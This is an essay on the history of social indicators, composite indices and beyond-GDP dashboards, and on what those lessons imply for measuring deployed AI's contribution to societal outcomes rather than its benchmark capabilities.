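# What fifty years of social indicators teach about measuring AI's value to society

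## What are social indicators, and what would it mean to measure AI's value to society?

A social indicator is a statistic, usually repeated over time, that people use to judge whether some condition of society is getting better or worse. Examples include unemployment rates, crime rates, life expectancy and survey answers about satisfaction with life. The term got its first meaning in the early 1960s, when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, working for NASA, tried to anticipate the space programme's side effects on American society. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Indicators*, the project had too little data to detect such effects and no systematic way of analysing them, so some of its members set out to design a system of statistics to do so. The field therefore began with the question of how a new technology affects society, which artificial intelligence (AI) raises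 again.

Researchers have never quite agreed on what counts as a social indicator. Knezo (1973), in *Social Indicators*, a review for the US Congress, quoted two researchers who called the term "an elusive concept". The strictest definition comes from Mancur Olson, the economist who was the main author of *Toward a Social Report*, a 1969 US government publication. Olson wanted a direct measure of welfare, so that if the number moves in the right direction and nothing else changes, people are better off. Rates of illness and crime meet this definition, but the number of doctors or police officers does not, because a city can hire more of either without becoming healthier or safer. Other researchers use the term for any data series that helps describe how a society is changing, which would include the share of people who do not smoke.

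### One city's health, measured several ways

Suppose a city wants to know whether its people are getting healthier. It could track life expectancy at birth, the share of adults who smoke, and the number of days in the past month on which illness kept residents from their normal activities. Each of these is an indicator, and a set of indicators shown side by side without being combined is a dashboard. England's Public Health Outcomes Framework is close to this. OHID's *Public health outcomes framework commentary May 2026* (2026), from the government office for health improvement, reports that emergency hospital admissions for falls among people aged 65 and over decreased slightly between 2023–24 and 2024–25. But if these admissions go down while some other problem gets worse, a dashboard doesn't show whether health as a whole has improved.

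A composite index combines several indicators into one overall score, using chosen weights and a chosen formula. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) built one for England, the Health Index, and published its 2021 figures in June 2023. The index gives each area a single score, down to local authorities, which typically have about 140,000 people. It combines 56 indicators in three domains. Healthy People covers outcomes such as illness and death, Healthy Lives covers behaviour and personal circumstances, and Healthy Places covers surroundings such as pollution. Scores are scaled so that England's 2015 level equals 100.

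A weight is the number that fixes how much one indicator counts against another. Most composite indices are averages of rescaled indicators, as *Composite Indicator(s)*, a European Commission publication, points out, so for three domains the formula would be

index = (w₁ × People) + (w₂ × Lives) + (w₃ × Places), where the three weights add up to 1.

Suppose a city starts at 100 in every domain and some years later scores 96 for Healthy People, 102 for Healthy Lives and 105 for Healthy Places. Its residents are sicker, but they smoke less and the air is cleaner. With equal weights the index rises to 101, but if Healthy People gets a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the same scores bring it down to 99. The ONS took its weights partly from factor analysis, which identifies indicators that tend to rise and fall together, but choosing that technique is also a decision.

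Olson would probably have objected to including the second and third domains, since clean air is a cause of health and not health itself. The ONS included them because England's chief medical officer had asked for an index that covered the causes of ill health as well as its occurrence. Someone who wants to act on a bad score needs to know about causes. But including causes means the score can rise while people get sicker, as it does in the invented city under equal weights.

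A headline indicator is one of a very few numbers meant to sum up progress for the public and decision-makers. It may be a composite, like the Health Index, or a single statistic, such as life expectancy. People still disagree about whether a society should have one. The United Nations (2026) summarized the views of governments and other contributors on what should be measured alongside economic output, and reported that some wanted no headline number, others wanted a few, and others wanted one composite index. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends treating composites as a way to start a discussion and warns that a badly built one can mislead policymakers.

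All of these measures depend on validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. The ONS, for example, decided against including the number of people receiving adult social care in its Health Index. Including it would have moved the score whenever the government changed the rules on who qualifies, even if nobody's health had changed. The problem is worse when the concept itself is unclear. Raymond Bauer, who edited the book that came out of the NASA project, observed that death rates were the main measure of health until the mid-1950s, and that illness short of death is much harder to define. Bauer suggested, in a passage Knezo quotes, measuring how far people can perform their roles as workers, students or parents.

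An indicator can also become less valid while its definition stays the same. For 2021, the ONS had no usable data for 21 of the Health Index's 56 indicators, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic and partly because some figures had not yet been published, and it often carried older scores forward. Only one indicator in five for children and young people had data that year, so the ONS left the whole group unchanged. The unchanged scores are not evidence that children's health held steady, and the ONS expected that school absence, one of the missing indicators, had risen.

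### Inputs, outputs, use and outcomes

Many disputes about indicators are about which of four levels someone is measuring. Inputs are what goes in, such as the money spent on schools. Outputs are what the provider delivers, such as lessons. Use is how much of it people take up, such as the hours pupils spend on a learning program. Outcomes are what changes for people, such as what pupils can do. The table applies these levels to the city and to deployed AI, meaning released AI systems that people or organisations are using.

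| Level | A school | A city's health | Deployed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money spent | Doctors employed | Capability scores |
| Outputs | Lessons given | Operations performed | Tasks done |
| Use | Hours of use | Residents who see a doctor | Numbers of users |
| Outcomes | What pupils can do | Years lived in good health | Changes in people's lives |

Governments have long been better at measuring the upper rows. Wilbur Cohen, a senior official in the US health and education department in the 1960s, complained that official statistics recorded how many doctors there were "but not how much illness they cure". He also found that the mass of education data included practically nothing on what students had learned. Knezo's review describes a similar problem in food aid. Officials cited bigger school lunch budgets and wider distribution of food stamps as signs that hunger was declining,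 but Robert Mendelsohn, a paediatrician, told a Senate committee that these figures were misleading. He proposed comparing families inside and outside the programmes on infant deaths, children's height and serious infections.

The upper rows fill up first because most social statistics, in Knezo's account, are by-products of administration. An agency has to know what it spent and how many people it served, but nobody has to find out what happened to those people. The same is probably true of AI. A company has to count its users to run a chatbot, but it would take a separate study to find out whether those users are better off.

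In the AI column, capability scores are inputs because they describe what a tool could do for a society, much as a surgeon's qualifications describe what the surgeon could do for a city. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that researchers use to score and compare AI models. With AI, use also comes before output, because a chatbot produces nothing until someone types a request, whereas a teacher can give a lesson that no one attends.

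An AI tutor for mathematics may use a model that scores very well on a mathematics benchmark. Most pupils in a city may have accounts, and the tutor may help them through thousands of exercises a day. All of this could be true whether the pupils are learning more than before or are handing in perfect homework but cannot add fractions in an exam. Telling these cases apart requires testing what the pupils can do unaided.

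Use can be better evidence of value than this example suggests. Adults who keep coming back to a tool, especially those who pay for it, presumably get something out of it and know their own needs better than a statistician does. That argument is reasonable for a translator or a programmer who buys a tool for work. It is weaker where users cannot easily judge the result, as with medical advice, or where what they want this evening differs from what they want for the year, as with the homework. Use also does not measure the effects on other people, such as the user's customers, competitors and colleagues. Outcome measures arrive late and reflect many causes, but they are the only ones of the four that bear directly on whether life has improved.

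### What GDP counts and what it leaves out

People usually use gross domestic product (GDP) to judge a technology's value to a country. GDP is the total value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period, mostly at market prices. It leaves out most unpaid work at home, and because it is a total, it doesn't show who gets the income. It also doesn't subtract damage to the environment or to health.

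These limits were known from the start. The economist Simon Kuznets prepared *National Income, 1929-32*, a U.S. Senate report published in 1934 that estimated a forerunner of GDP. Kuznets left out the work of housewives in some 30 million families, partly because there was no reliable basis for valuing it. He pointed out that this distorted the trend as well as the total, because families did more for themselves in the Depression while the market economy shrank. He also wrote that a country's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above", because the total does not show how income is distributed and no such figure measures how hard or unpleasant the work was. People who quote the sentence often drop the words "as defined above". Kuznets was objecting to readers who forget what the number contains, and he thought that income per head, corrected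 for prices, did shed light on economic welfare.

Free digital services have created a new version of the problem of unpaid work. If a household stops paying an adviser and asks a free chatbot instead, measured output falls, other things being equal, even if the advice is just as good. According to *Counting What Counts* (May 2026), a report by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP commissioned by the UN Secretary-General, much of the value of such free services is likely to stay outside headline GDP even after statisticians have revised the national accounts.

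The same report has a short passage on AI. It compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised average incomes but brought decades in which living standards stagnated for many people and working conditions got worse. The group writes that AI may bring much faster productivity growth, but also mass unemployment and new weapons. Because these could happen together, judging AI "by its contribution to GDP alone would be myopic". The group presents no data on AI here, but its argument depends only on the fact that GDP can rise while other things people care about get worse. The report shows this happening in Northern America, where GDP grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, yet healthy life expectancy stagnated from the early 2010s and was falling before the pandemic. GDP still has some use in judging AI because, as the group accepts, higher output can pay for hospitals and schools.

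The group's alternative, a dashboard of 31 indicators, has no entry for AI. Its framework treats technological capacity as an "enabler" of progress, and the group gave enablers no indicators so that the dashboard would show only outcomes. The dashboard would therefore reflect AI through its effects on incomes, health, loneliness, trust and other outcomes. This follows Olson's strict definition, but it means a country could see all 31 indicators change without knowing what part AI had played.

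### The question about AI

Put exactly, the question is this: given stated societal goals, how could anyone tell whether deployed AI moves a society towards them?

The goals have to come from outside the statistics. The encyclopedia entry lists three requirements for using an indicator as a policy target: people must agree on what needs improving, they must be able to decide unambiguously what "better" means, and it must make sense to add up the figures at the level where the policy applies. Health meets all three fairly well. *Measuring Progress Towards Social Goals*, an early paper, matched about 20 indicators to goals, and for health it used life expectancy at birth and the number of people with chronic disabilities. A goal such as a flourishing culture or a healthy democracy is harder to measure this way.

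Albert Biderman, a sociologist on the NASA project, took 81 national goals that a US presidential commission had formulated in 1960 and looked for matching series in two standard volumes of official statistics. He found data for 59 percent of them. All ten health goals and all nine economic growth goals had a match, but only three of the 13 goals for the arts, sciences and technology did. Coverage was also poor for goals about the democratic process and the status of the individual. Even 59 percent overstates what the statistics of the time covered, because Biderman counted all five education goals as matched in the same decade in which Cohen could find almost nothing on what students learned. Statistical offices have since filled many gaps, but a series whose title matches a goal may still measure the wrong level.

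The word "moves" in the question implies causation. If a city's health improves after its clinics adopt AI, the cause may be a new vaccine or a mild winter. Telling these apart requires an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI.

Measuring AI's value to society is easy to confuse with capability testing and safety testing. Capability tests measure what a model can do, typically with a benchmark. Safety tests check whether a model is dangerous, for instance whether it would help someone build a weapon or deceive the people in charge of it. Both examine the model, and both can take place before the public has used it. Nobody can measure its value to society from the model alone, because that value depends on who uses the system, what they use it for and what they stop doing as a result. Medicine makes a similar distinction. A laboratory can establish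 that a drug kills a bacterium, and a trial can establish that patients tolerate it, but a city's death rate may still not fall because the people who need the drug never get it. The death rate couldn't replace the safety trial either, since it would reveal a poisonous drug only after people had died.

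## Why did the social indicators movement of the 1960s and 1970s stall?

The movement grew out of the NASA project on the space programme's side effects (Helliwell, 2018, *What's special about happiness as a social indicator?*). The project had too little data to determine what those effects were. In the resulting book, *Social Indicators* (1966), Raymond Bauer and his main co-authors, Albert Biderman and Bertram Gross, asked for more statistics, a regular social report and a system of social accounts that could guide policy.

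That was a reasonable request, but it changed the task from finding out what one technology was doing to society, as NASA had asked, to describing society as a whole. Knezo's 1973 review for Congress reprints a list of research that Gross and a colleague, Michael Springer, still thought necessary. The list includes finding out how far space and military research had spilled over into other technology, and how to estimate the social impacts of innovations at all. People who respond to AI by building a general dashboard of society could also end up still needing to work out how to estimate AI's effects.

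The movement grew quickly because economists seemed to have shown what good indicators could do. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* (Cobb and Rixford, 1998) traces much of the enthusiasm to the 1964 tax cut, whose effects econometric models appeared to have predicted accurately. Economists gained influence in Washington, and other social scientists wanted the same for their own fields. They also thought that economic statistics gave little warning of the decade's social conflicts.

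In March 1966 President Lyndon Johnson asked the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to develop social statistics to go alongside the economic ones. In response, the department published *Toward a Social Report* (1969), directed by Mancur Olson, on the last day of Johnson's presidency. *Time* magazine's article *Social Policy* called it a farewell gift to Richard Nixon. The report covered subjects from health and poverty to crime and alienation in 101 pages. Taeuber (1970), in a review also called *Toward A Social Report*, remarked on how short it was and how much of it dealt with problems of measurement. Olson's team meant it as a model for an annual report, but the department never turned it into an annual series.

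### The campaign for a Council of Social Advisers

Walter Mondale, a senator from Minnesota, proposed a permanent Council of Social Advisers in *Social Advisers, Social Accounting, and the Presidency*. He modeled it on the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress had created in 1946. It would have three members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and a staff of young social scientists. The council would develop social indicators and monitor conditions in the country, and the president would have to report every year on subjects such as education, housing, personal security and social mobility.

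Mondale's best evidence came from decisions officials had made without knowing basic facts. Joseph Califano, who had been Johnson's chief domestic policy assistant, told a Senate hearing that in 1965 the welfare department did not know who was on welfare. Many people believed the rolls were full of men who could work. It took almost two years to establish that only about 50,000 of the 7.3 million recipients, fewer than one in a hundred, were men who could possibly be called able-bodied.

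Congress's auditors calculated that the Job Corps, a training programme for poor young people, spent $6,000 to $8,000 a year on each trainee and that 65 percent of participants could count as successes. The Nixon administration took this as a poor result, and some 17,000 trainees lost their places. Mondale asked what the alternatives would have achieved. When members of Congress requested comparable figures for other programmes, the auditors reported that none were available. Later figures put the success rate of JOBS, one of the programmes the administration had preferred, at only 30 to 50 percent. Mondale concluded that partial social accounting permits unwise decisions and may even encourage them.

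The example supports that conclusion better than it supports the Job Corps. A programme can have a low success rate because it takes people who are harder to help. Neither rate shows how the trainees would have done without training, so a council that published both would still have needed to estimate that.

Officials under both Johnson and Nixon said they favoured social reporting, but they opposed a new council, arguing that existing agencies could do the work. In July 1969 the Budget Bureau testified against Mondale's bill. Three days later Nixon created a National Goals Research Staff inside the White House and told it to report every Fourth of July. It produced one report, in 1970, which the *New York Times* called a "disappointing evasion of responsibility" because it set out neither goals nor priorities. Frank Popper, a critic of social accounting whom Knezo cites, noticed that the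 report's discussion of the consumer movement did not mention Ralph Nader, the movement's best-known campaigner. The White House then disbanded the staff.

Mondale thought this showed why the council needed a basis in law. Presidents had at first opposed the Council of Economic Advisers, the National Security Council and the Council on Environmental Quality, but came to rely on them after Congress created them. Congress never created Mondale's council. The first bill, in 1967, did not get out of committee. The Senate passed later versions in 1970 and 1972, but the House did not act on either. Mondale introduced the bill again in January 1973, without success.

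### Guidance now or description first

Some of the opposition came from inside the movement. Eleanor Sheldon, who had worked on indicators at the Russell Sage Foundation and became president of the Social Science Research Council in 1972, thought that a Council of Social Advisers was premature. In 1970 she and Howard Freeman argued that social accounts could not copy economic ones because social goals were more ambiguous, social problems were harder to understand, and economists had much clearer theories than anyone who studied society as a whole. Sheldon wanted researchers to collect descriptive data first, then develop categories that would let them generalise, and only later try to explain social change. Under her presidency the Social Science Research Council opposed even an annual social report.

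Sheldon had learned this approach from William Ogburn, the sociologist who had directed *Recent Social Trends*, a report for President Herbert Hoover. Ogburn believed that social reports should give facts and trends without interpretation. His report appeared in 1933, at the low point of the Depression, and filled more than 1,500 pages. Cobb and Rixford write that it did little to help anyone understand or end the Depression.

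The argument about theory was strong, because a government that wants to change a number needs to know what affects it. In 1972 Sheldon and the sociologist Kenneth Land set out conditions an indicator should meet before anyone used it for policy. They wanted agreement that it reflected the problem, a sound account of cause and effect, a stated social goal, and some idea of what action would produce the desired change. Knezo reports that they considered explanation the weakest part of their field.

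The argument about ambiguous goals is less convincing, because economic concepts were once unclear too. When the US census tried to count the unemployed in 1930, officials had not settled what unemployment was. They had to decide, for instance, how to classify strikers, people who occasionally helped in a family business and people looking for their first job. According to Cobb and Rixford, they sorted everyone into seven categories and hoped to agree on a definition afterwards. Some categories turned out to contain both employed and unemployed people, so the census could not supply the baseline the government wanted. Unemployment became a clear measure because people later decided what it should mean. The episode also counts against Sheldon's order of work, since the census takers collected the data before defining the concept.

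Mondale's case for a council also had a weakness. He suggested that the 1960s might have gone differently if a council had been reporting on conditions in Watts, Detroit and Newark before the riots there. But he also wrote that social scientists already understood those conditions and had published what they knew. If so, their work lacked attention from people in power. More data alone would not have changed that, though a report carrying the president's name might have.

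The researchers got much of what they wanted. The National Science Foundation expected to spend almost $5 million on indicators research in the 1973 fiscal year, and it paid for a centre in Washington to coordinate the work. One of its grants went to Donald Campbell, who later formulated Campbell's law about how using indicators to make decisions corrupts them. Other money funded surveys of life satisfaction. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Indicators*, Sheldon and Robert Parke described the purpose of indicators in a 1975 *Science* article as improving the understanding of a society's main features, how they relate to each other and how they change. Funders had deadlines for this open-ended work. As early as November 1971, Murray Aborn of the National Science Foundation had warned researchers that progress was slower than expected and that their field could lose its special status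 in the foundation's budget.

### How the federal volumes became chartbooks

The federal government produced three large volumes called *Social Indicators*. The Office of Management and Budget published the first in 1974, and the Census Bureau had published two more by 1981. Knezo, writing shortly before the first appeared, expected it to recommend which indicators agencies should use to analyse the achievements and deficiencies of their programmes. Instead, it contained hundreds of pages of charts and tables, arranged by subject, with almost no interpretation.

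The government published its social indicators with little interpretation, so readers had to work out for themselves what the figures meant and what anyone should do about them. Cobb and Rixford blame political pressure inside the Nixon administration, and the Carter administration kept the same format. Denis Johnston, who oversaw the second and third volumes, later wrote that officials had given up the original idea of a social report in favour of a more "factual" and "neutral" presentation. A government that explains why poverty or crime has risen has to say whether its own policies are to blame, and it can avoid this by publishing only the figures.

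Leaving out the explanation did not make the charts neutral. The usual measure of crime at the time was the FBI's index of crimes reported to the police, and Biderman had pointed out that improvements in society could push it up. For example, if more households buy insurance, more of them report thefts, because insurers require a police report. The recorded crime rate then rises even if thieves steal no more than before. Someone who sees only the rising line will conclude that crime is getting worse.

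Officials had appealed to plain facts in this way before. Massachusetts set up a labour statistics bureau in 1869 under two directors who openly sympathised with workers and collected figures to show that employers underpaid them. Property owners objected, and in 1873 the governor replaced the directors with Carroll Wright, who promised to collect facts without theorising. Wright also publicly argued that the facts would prevent labour agitation. Cobb and Rixford call the result "pseudo-objectivity" and think it shaped American social statistics for the next century. "Pseudo" may be unfair to many of the statisticians who followed Wright, since a bureau that sets out to prove a theory isn't a reliable source either. But choosing what to count is a judgement, and readers can question it more easily when statisticians state it openly.

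### Testing the explanations

The third federal volume was the last. In the 1980s the coordination centre in Washington closed, several international agencies stopped their work on indicators, and other governments ended their reports. In 1989 the *Journal of Public Policy* published a symposium, *Whatever Happened to Social Indicators?*, in which people who had worked in the field tried to explain the decline. They and later historians have blamed conservative politics, economic trouble, the lack of a theory and of a common unit of measurement, and the indicators' failure to be useful to policymakers.

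Comparing the United States with Europe helps test these explanations. Britain began a regular social report in 1970 and France in 1973. By 1977 the Dutch, Spanish, Danish and Austrian governments had started their own. The British and Dutch reports were still appearing at the end of the century. Surveys and reports that survived in the United States provide a second test.

The encyclopedia entry describes new governments in the early 1980s, in the United States and elsewhere, that relied more on conservative ideology and less on social data. This political explanation fits the timing, but conservative governments evidently tolerated social statistics, at least when the statistics were already established or covered a subject the governments cared about. Britain kept publishing *Social Trends* every year under Margaret Thatcher, and West Germany started the *Datenreport* series in 1983 under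 a conservative chancellor. In the United States, a law of April 1988, when Ronald Reagan was president, required an annual report on education indicators.

Economic trouble is a similarly incomplete explanation. Large deficits gave governments a reason to cut spending, and statistics are easy to cut because few voters notice. But most Western countries had downturns in this period, so the economy explains the timing of the cuts better than it explains why the American report disappeared and the British one survived.

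Martin Bulmer, a contributor to the 1989 symposium, put more weight on theory. According to Cotterell and Crothers in *Social indicators and social reporting in New Zealand*, he argued that no general theory in sociology, political science or social psychology could serve as the basis for a set of indicators. He was right, but Europe had no such theory either. The history of economic statistics also counts against his explanation. Many people lost faith in econometric models in the 1970s, when the models failed to prevent rising inflation and unemployment, but the Council of Economic Advisers went on publishing its monthly *Economic Indicators*. The lack of a theory probably did its damage indirectly, because without one, writers of social reports could say little about causes, which made the reports easier to cancel.

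Bulmer also pointed to the lack of a common unit. Economists can add cars to haircuts because both have prices, but there is no obvious way to add burglaries to years of schooling. This made it hard to build a single social measure to rival GDP, though it didn't prevent anyone from publishing separate figures. Sweden's Level of Living Survey, which began in 1968, was deliberately designed without a single measure of welfare. Bulmer's remaining objection was that people disagree about which changes are good, but this matters much less for indicators such as infant mortality, which almost everyone wants to fall.

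The charge that the indicators were useless is harder to dismiss. Frank Andrews, another contributor to the symposium, thought that developers had failed to show policymakers what the indicators were good for. When Caplan and Barton surveyed senior federal executives in 1975 about the first *Social Indicators* volume, no more than 4 percent had used it in their work, although more than a third reported using social indicators from other sources. Officials wanted social data, but they had little need for a book that mostly reprinted figures they could get elsewhere. Even useful figures might not have changed their decisions. Peter Henriot, a political scientist whom Knezo quotes, observed that political pressure had determined where Chicago put its public housing and that no amount of information about social costs would have made much difference.

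The National Crime Victimization Survey is an example of a more useful product. A presidential commission on crime had started asking samples of the public whether they had been victims, because police records miss crimes that nobody reports. The early surveys generally found at least twice as much crime as the police had recorded. They also showed the victims' age, sex, race and income, which the FBI's index did not. The survey has weaknesses, since people forget or misdate events from months earlier. But it answered a definite question that existing records could not, and it had a permanent home in the Bureau of Justice Statistics. It did not depend on a general theory of society or share a common unit with health or education. The American Housing Survey and annual federal reports on health and on education also survived.

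Who owned a report seems to have strongly affected whether it lasted. The encyclopedia entry attributes part of the difference between the United States and other countries to the lack of a central US statistical office. Individual departments collect most US statistics, so the education department had a reason to protect its own report, but no department had the same reason to protect a report covering all subjects. Heinz-Herbert Noll and Wolfgang Zapf, whom Cobb and Rixford cite, add that the European countries with lasting reports had welfare states with explicit social programmes, and governments that expected to intervene.

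New Zealand's experience suggests that a central statistical office is not enough to sustain work on social indicators. Its Department of Statistics published a social trends volume in 1977, which it intended to repeat regularly, and from 1980 it carried out a social indicators survey of nearly 7,000 people. Interest then faded during the economic reforms of the 1980s. The department had the staff and methods, but the government was not asking for the results. Cotterell and Crothers comment that the reform period was arguably when the country most needed to measure social effects.

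Politics and budgets therefore explain why the American effort collapsed when it did, and much of the contrast with Europe arose because no American institution was responsible for the reports. Publishing charts without explanations made their loss easy to accept. These judgements rest on a handful of countries. The survival of a European report shows that a government could keep a broad social report going for decades without solving the theoretical problems that the movement's critics emphasised, though it does not prove that ministers used the report.

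### Verdicts after the decline

Cobb and Rixford gave a more general explanation. They argued that the movement failed because it described social conditions without analysing why they existed, and people can rarely solve a problem without some idea of its cause. They worked for Redefining Progress, an organisation that had developed its own alternative to GDP, and were writing for a new generation of local indicator projects.

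Their historical model is the work of Louis-René Villermé in France and William Farr in England during the early Industrial Revolution. Both found that death rates were consistently higher in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones when other factors were equal, a pattern that a national table of death rates could not have shown. The finding challenged the common belief that bad air or living near a river was the main danger to health, and implied that improving public health would require economic reform.

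A modern example comes from Honolulu, where members of a community project asked whether more tourism would create more jobs. They compared the size of the industry with the number of jobs in the region, found that growth in tourism did not necessarily bring employment, and concluded that the city should diversify its economy. Comparing the two series is better than only publishing them, but it is still weak evidence about cause, since jobs might have fallen further without the extra tourists. Cobb and Rixford give a similar warning from California, where politicians credited a tough sentencing law with a fall in crime. The state's economy had recovered at the same time, and crime fell comparably in New York and Houston without such a law.

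Some of their own cases also show that analysis may not lead to action. Researchers had linked smoking to disease from the 1950s onward, but by the two authors' account, no significant action followed until a wider campaign against drugs included smoking. Water pollution laws owed more to photographs of dead fish than to careful measurements. Explaining a problem is often necessary for choosing the right remedy, but it doesn't make people willing to apply it.

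The diagnosis is also a little unfair to Sheldon's side of the dispute. She and her colleagues wanted to explain social change eventually, and the long-running surveys that began in those years gave later researchers the data to try. The criticism does hold for the federal volumes. Even a perfect set of charts on jobs, health and education before and after the moon landings would not have shown NASA what the space programme had changed.

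By 2017 some researchers no longer saw the movement as a failure. Kenneth Land and Alex Michalos, who had worked in the field since its early years, published a review that asked whether the promise of the 1960s had been fulfilled. In their view, the field slowed in the 1980s, mostly in the United States, and had been growing again since the mid-1990s. Michalos and Land report in *Survey on Agenda for the Future of Social Indicators/Quality of Life Research* that 20 colleagues published comments on the review. Veenhoven (2017), in *Co-development of Happiness Research*, credited the movement with helping happiness research develop. Tsai (2018), in *Social Indicators Movement and Human Agency*, was more critical but shared the view that future work should pay more attention to human agency, meaning people's capacity to act for themselves.

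Most of these commentators had spent their careers in the field and judged it largely as a branch of research, and by that standard it did well. But Mondale had wanted a national report that the government was obliged to produce and the public would notice. The United States came close to this again in 2010, when Congress authorised a Key National Indicator System, with plans for a public website where people could check the state of the country and their own communities. Mondale had expected that a basis in law would be enough to keep such a system alive, but seven years after Congress authorised this one, Land and Michalos were still describing its launch as a future event.

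## How did measures of wellbeing return after 1990?

The United Nations brought the measurement of social progress back to public attention in 1990, when its Development Programme published the first *Human Development Report*, directed by the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq. Haq thought GDP would continue to dominate public debate until there was an equally simple alternative. Amartya Sen, an economist who worked on the report, doubted that one number could adequately describe such a complicated subject. Haq wanted one anyway, as crude as national income but better at reflecting how people live. The resulting Human Development Index rescales life expectancy, education and income per head and gives them equal weight.

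This got around a problem Martin Bulmer had seen in the first wave, the lack of a common unit. It also gave journalists a ranking. In the first edition, Sri Lanka and Costa Rica ranked far higher on the index than by income, while Oman and Saudi Arabia ranked far lower.

The Genuine Progress Indicator uses money as its common unit. Redefining Progress, the organisation where Cobb and Rixford later wrote their history of social indicators, published it in 1995. The calculation starts with household consumption and lowers the total when incomes are more unequal. It then adds estimated values for volunteering and for housework, which Kuznets left out of national income in 1934. Finally, it subtracts the estimated costs of crime, pollution, lost leisure and the depletion of natural resources.

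In the first version, the American figure per head rose until about 1970 and then fell for more than two decades, while GDP per head kept growing. But the people who build the indicator have to choose prices for lost leisure and ruined wetlands, because no market sets them. The economist Eric Neumayer later argued that much of the gap between the two figures came from questionable choices, such as letting the charge for long-term environmental damage accumulate year after year.

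### From one number to a dashboard

By the 2000s governments had taken up the subject. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on a European research project about alternative indicators, lists a 2007 EU conference called Beyond GDP and an OECD project on measuring the progress of societies. In 2008 French president Nicolas Sarkozy asked the economists Sen, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission. In their 2009 report, they urged statisticians to shift emphasis from measuring production to measuring people's wellbeing. They also separated current wellbeing from sustainability, which depends on whether a country maintains what future people will need, such as equipment, skills and natural resources.

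The commission recommended a dashboard with separate indicators for sustainability. It compared a single combined measure to a car gauge that added the speed to the remaining fuel, which would be no help to a driver who needs to know both. The first wave's reports had mostly described present conditions, so a country could have looked healthy in them while it was emptying its aquifers.

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, put much of this into practice in 2011 with its Better Life Initiative, which compares countries on 11 topics, including housing, jobs, health and work-life balance. Visitors to its website can rank the countries using their own weights for each topic, so the OECD doesn't have to decide whether health matters more than housing. The initiative also gave the work a permanent institution, which the American reports of the 1970s had lacked. An OECD centre publishes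 a regular report, *How's Life?*, and, according to the Joint Research Centre, collects information on what individual countries have tried.

In 1972 King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan coined the term Gross National Happiness for what a government should aim for. It covers sustainable development, conservation, culture and good governance, according to Global Issues' *Looking beyond GDP to reach the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025). It remained a principle for more than three decades, until researchers built an index from national surveys in 2008 and 2010. The index has 33 indicators in nine domains, including time use and the vitality of communities. A person counts as happy if they meet a set standard in about two-thirds of the weighted indicators. Because the index combines each person's results before averaging across the country, it can show whether the same people lack sleep,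 schooling and safety, which separate national averages would hide.

The British prime minister David Cameron launched a national wellbeing programme in 2010. The ONS spent several months asking the public what mattered to them before choosing its measures. From April 2011 it asked a large sample of adults how satisfied they were with their lives, how worthwhile they found the things they did, and how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before. American researchers had studied life satisfaction since the first wave, but the British programme made it a regular official statistic. The programme now has 59 indicators. The United Nations (2026) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic led to a stronger focus on inequality, including unpaid care work.

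The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) supplied a list of goals that governments had formally adopted, which the first wave had also lacked. In 2015 all the UN's member states adopted 17 goals with 169 targets, and statisticians then drew up more than 230 indicators to track them. Governments had agreed on what should improve before anyone settled how to measure it. But few citizens can follow that many indicators, and the list doesn't show which ones matter most.

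### What *Counting What Counts* proposes

The UN then set out to make a shorter list. In 2023 a policy brief from Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a UN dashboard with "a limited number of key indicators". Governments took up the idea in the Pact for the Future in September 2024. They committed to having independent experts recommend indicators and then holding their own talks on measures of progress (United Nations University, 2026).

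Guterres appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as chairs. Its 14 members included Stiglitz and two former chief statisticians of the OECD. Under the group's mandate, the indicators had to be both "country-owned and universally applicable". These aims are in tension, because a measure that a country adapts to its own needs is harder to compare with other countries' measures.

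The group published *Counting What Counts* in May 2026. Basu presented its dashboard as a middle ground between the long list of the SDGs and the single figure of GDP. Speakers at a UN event the previous October had called for 15 to 20 indicators, but the final list has 31, grouped into four components.

| Component | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths, greenhouse gas emissions, violence against women by partners |
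| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, youth not in work or education, environmental assets |

Several of these indicators respond to old complaints. One is the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care, which avoids having to put a price on that work. A multidimensional poverty index counts people who lack several basic things at once, much as Bhutan's method does. For sustainability, the group adopted the Stiglitz commission's idea of tracking what a country passes on, in the form of produced, human, social, institutional and natural capital. If a country builds factories by clearing forests, the dashboard should record both the gain and the loss. The group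 admits that these indicators need more work. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari add, in a 2026 policy brief, that such measures have seldom been applied in developing countries.

The group restricted the dashboard to outcomes because it thought this would make the results easier to interpret. An earlier framework, in the UN Chief Executives Board's *Valuing What Counts* (2022), had combined three outcomes with three "process elements", one of which was innovative and ethical economies. Not all 31 indicators are outcomes, though. The share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road measures access to something governments provide, and people who live near a road may still be unable to afford the bus.

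Fifteen of the 31 indicators come from the SDGs, partly because some governments did not want a second reporting system. Many countries therefore already have some of the data, and by July 2026 Mexico had mapped 21 of the 31 indicators. Using SDG indicators also favours what statisticians already know how to collect. Intentional homicide, for example, is one of only two indicators of security, although the group notes that theft may be more common than violence in many places.

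### The gaps the group admits

The report's annex lists problems with the data for almost every indicator. Only 18 percent of countries have figures on satisfaction with public services, and 26 percent on whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. Data on conflict deaths exist for only a third of the countries in conflict. GDP figures come out every quarter, while several of the dashboard's indicators arrive two to four years late on average.

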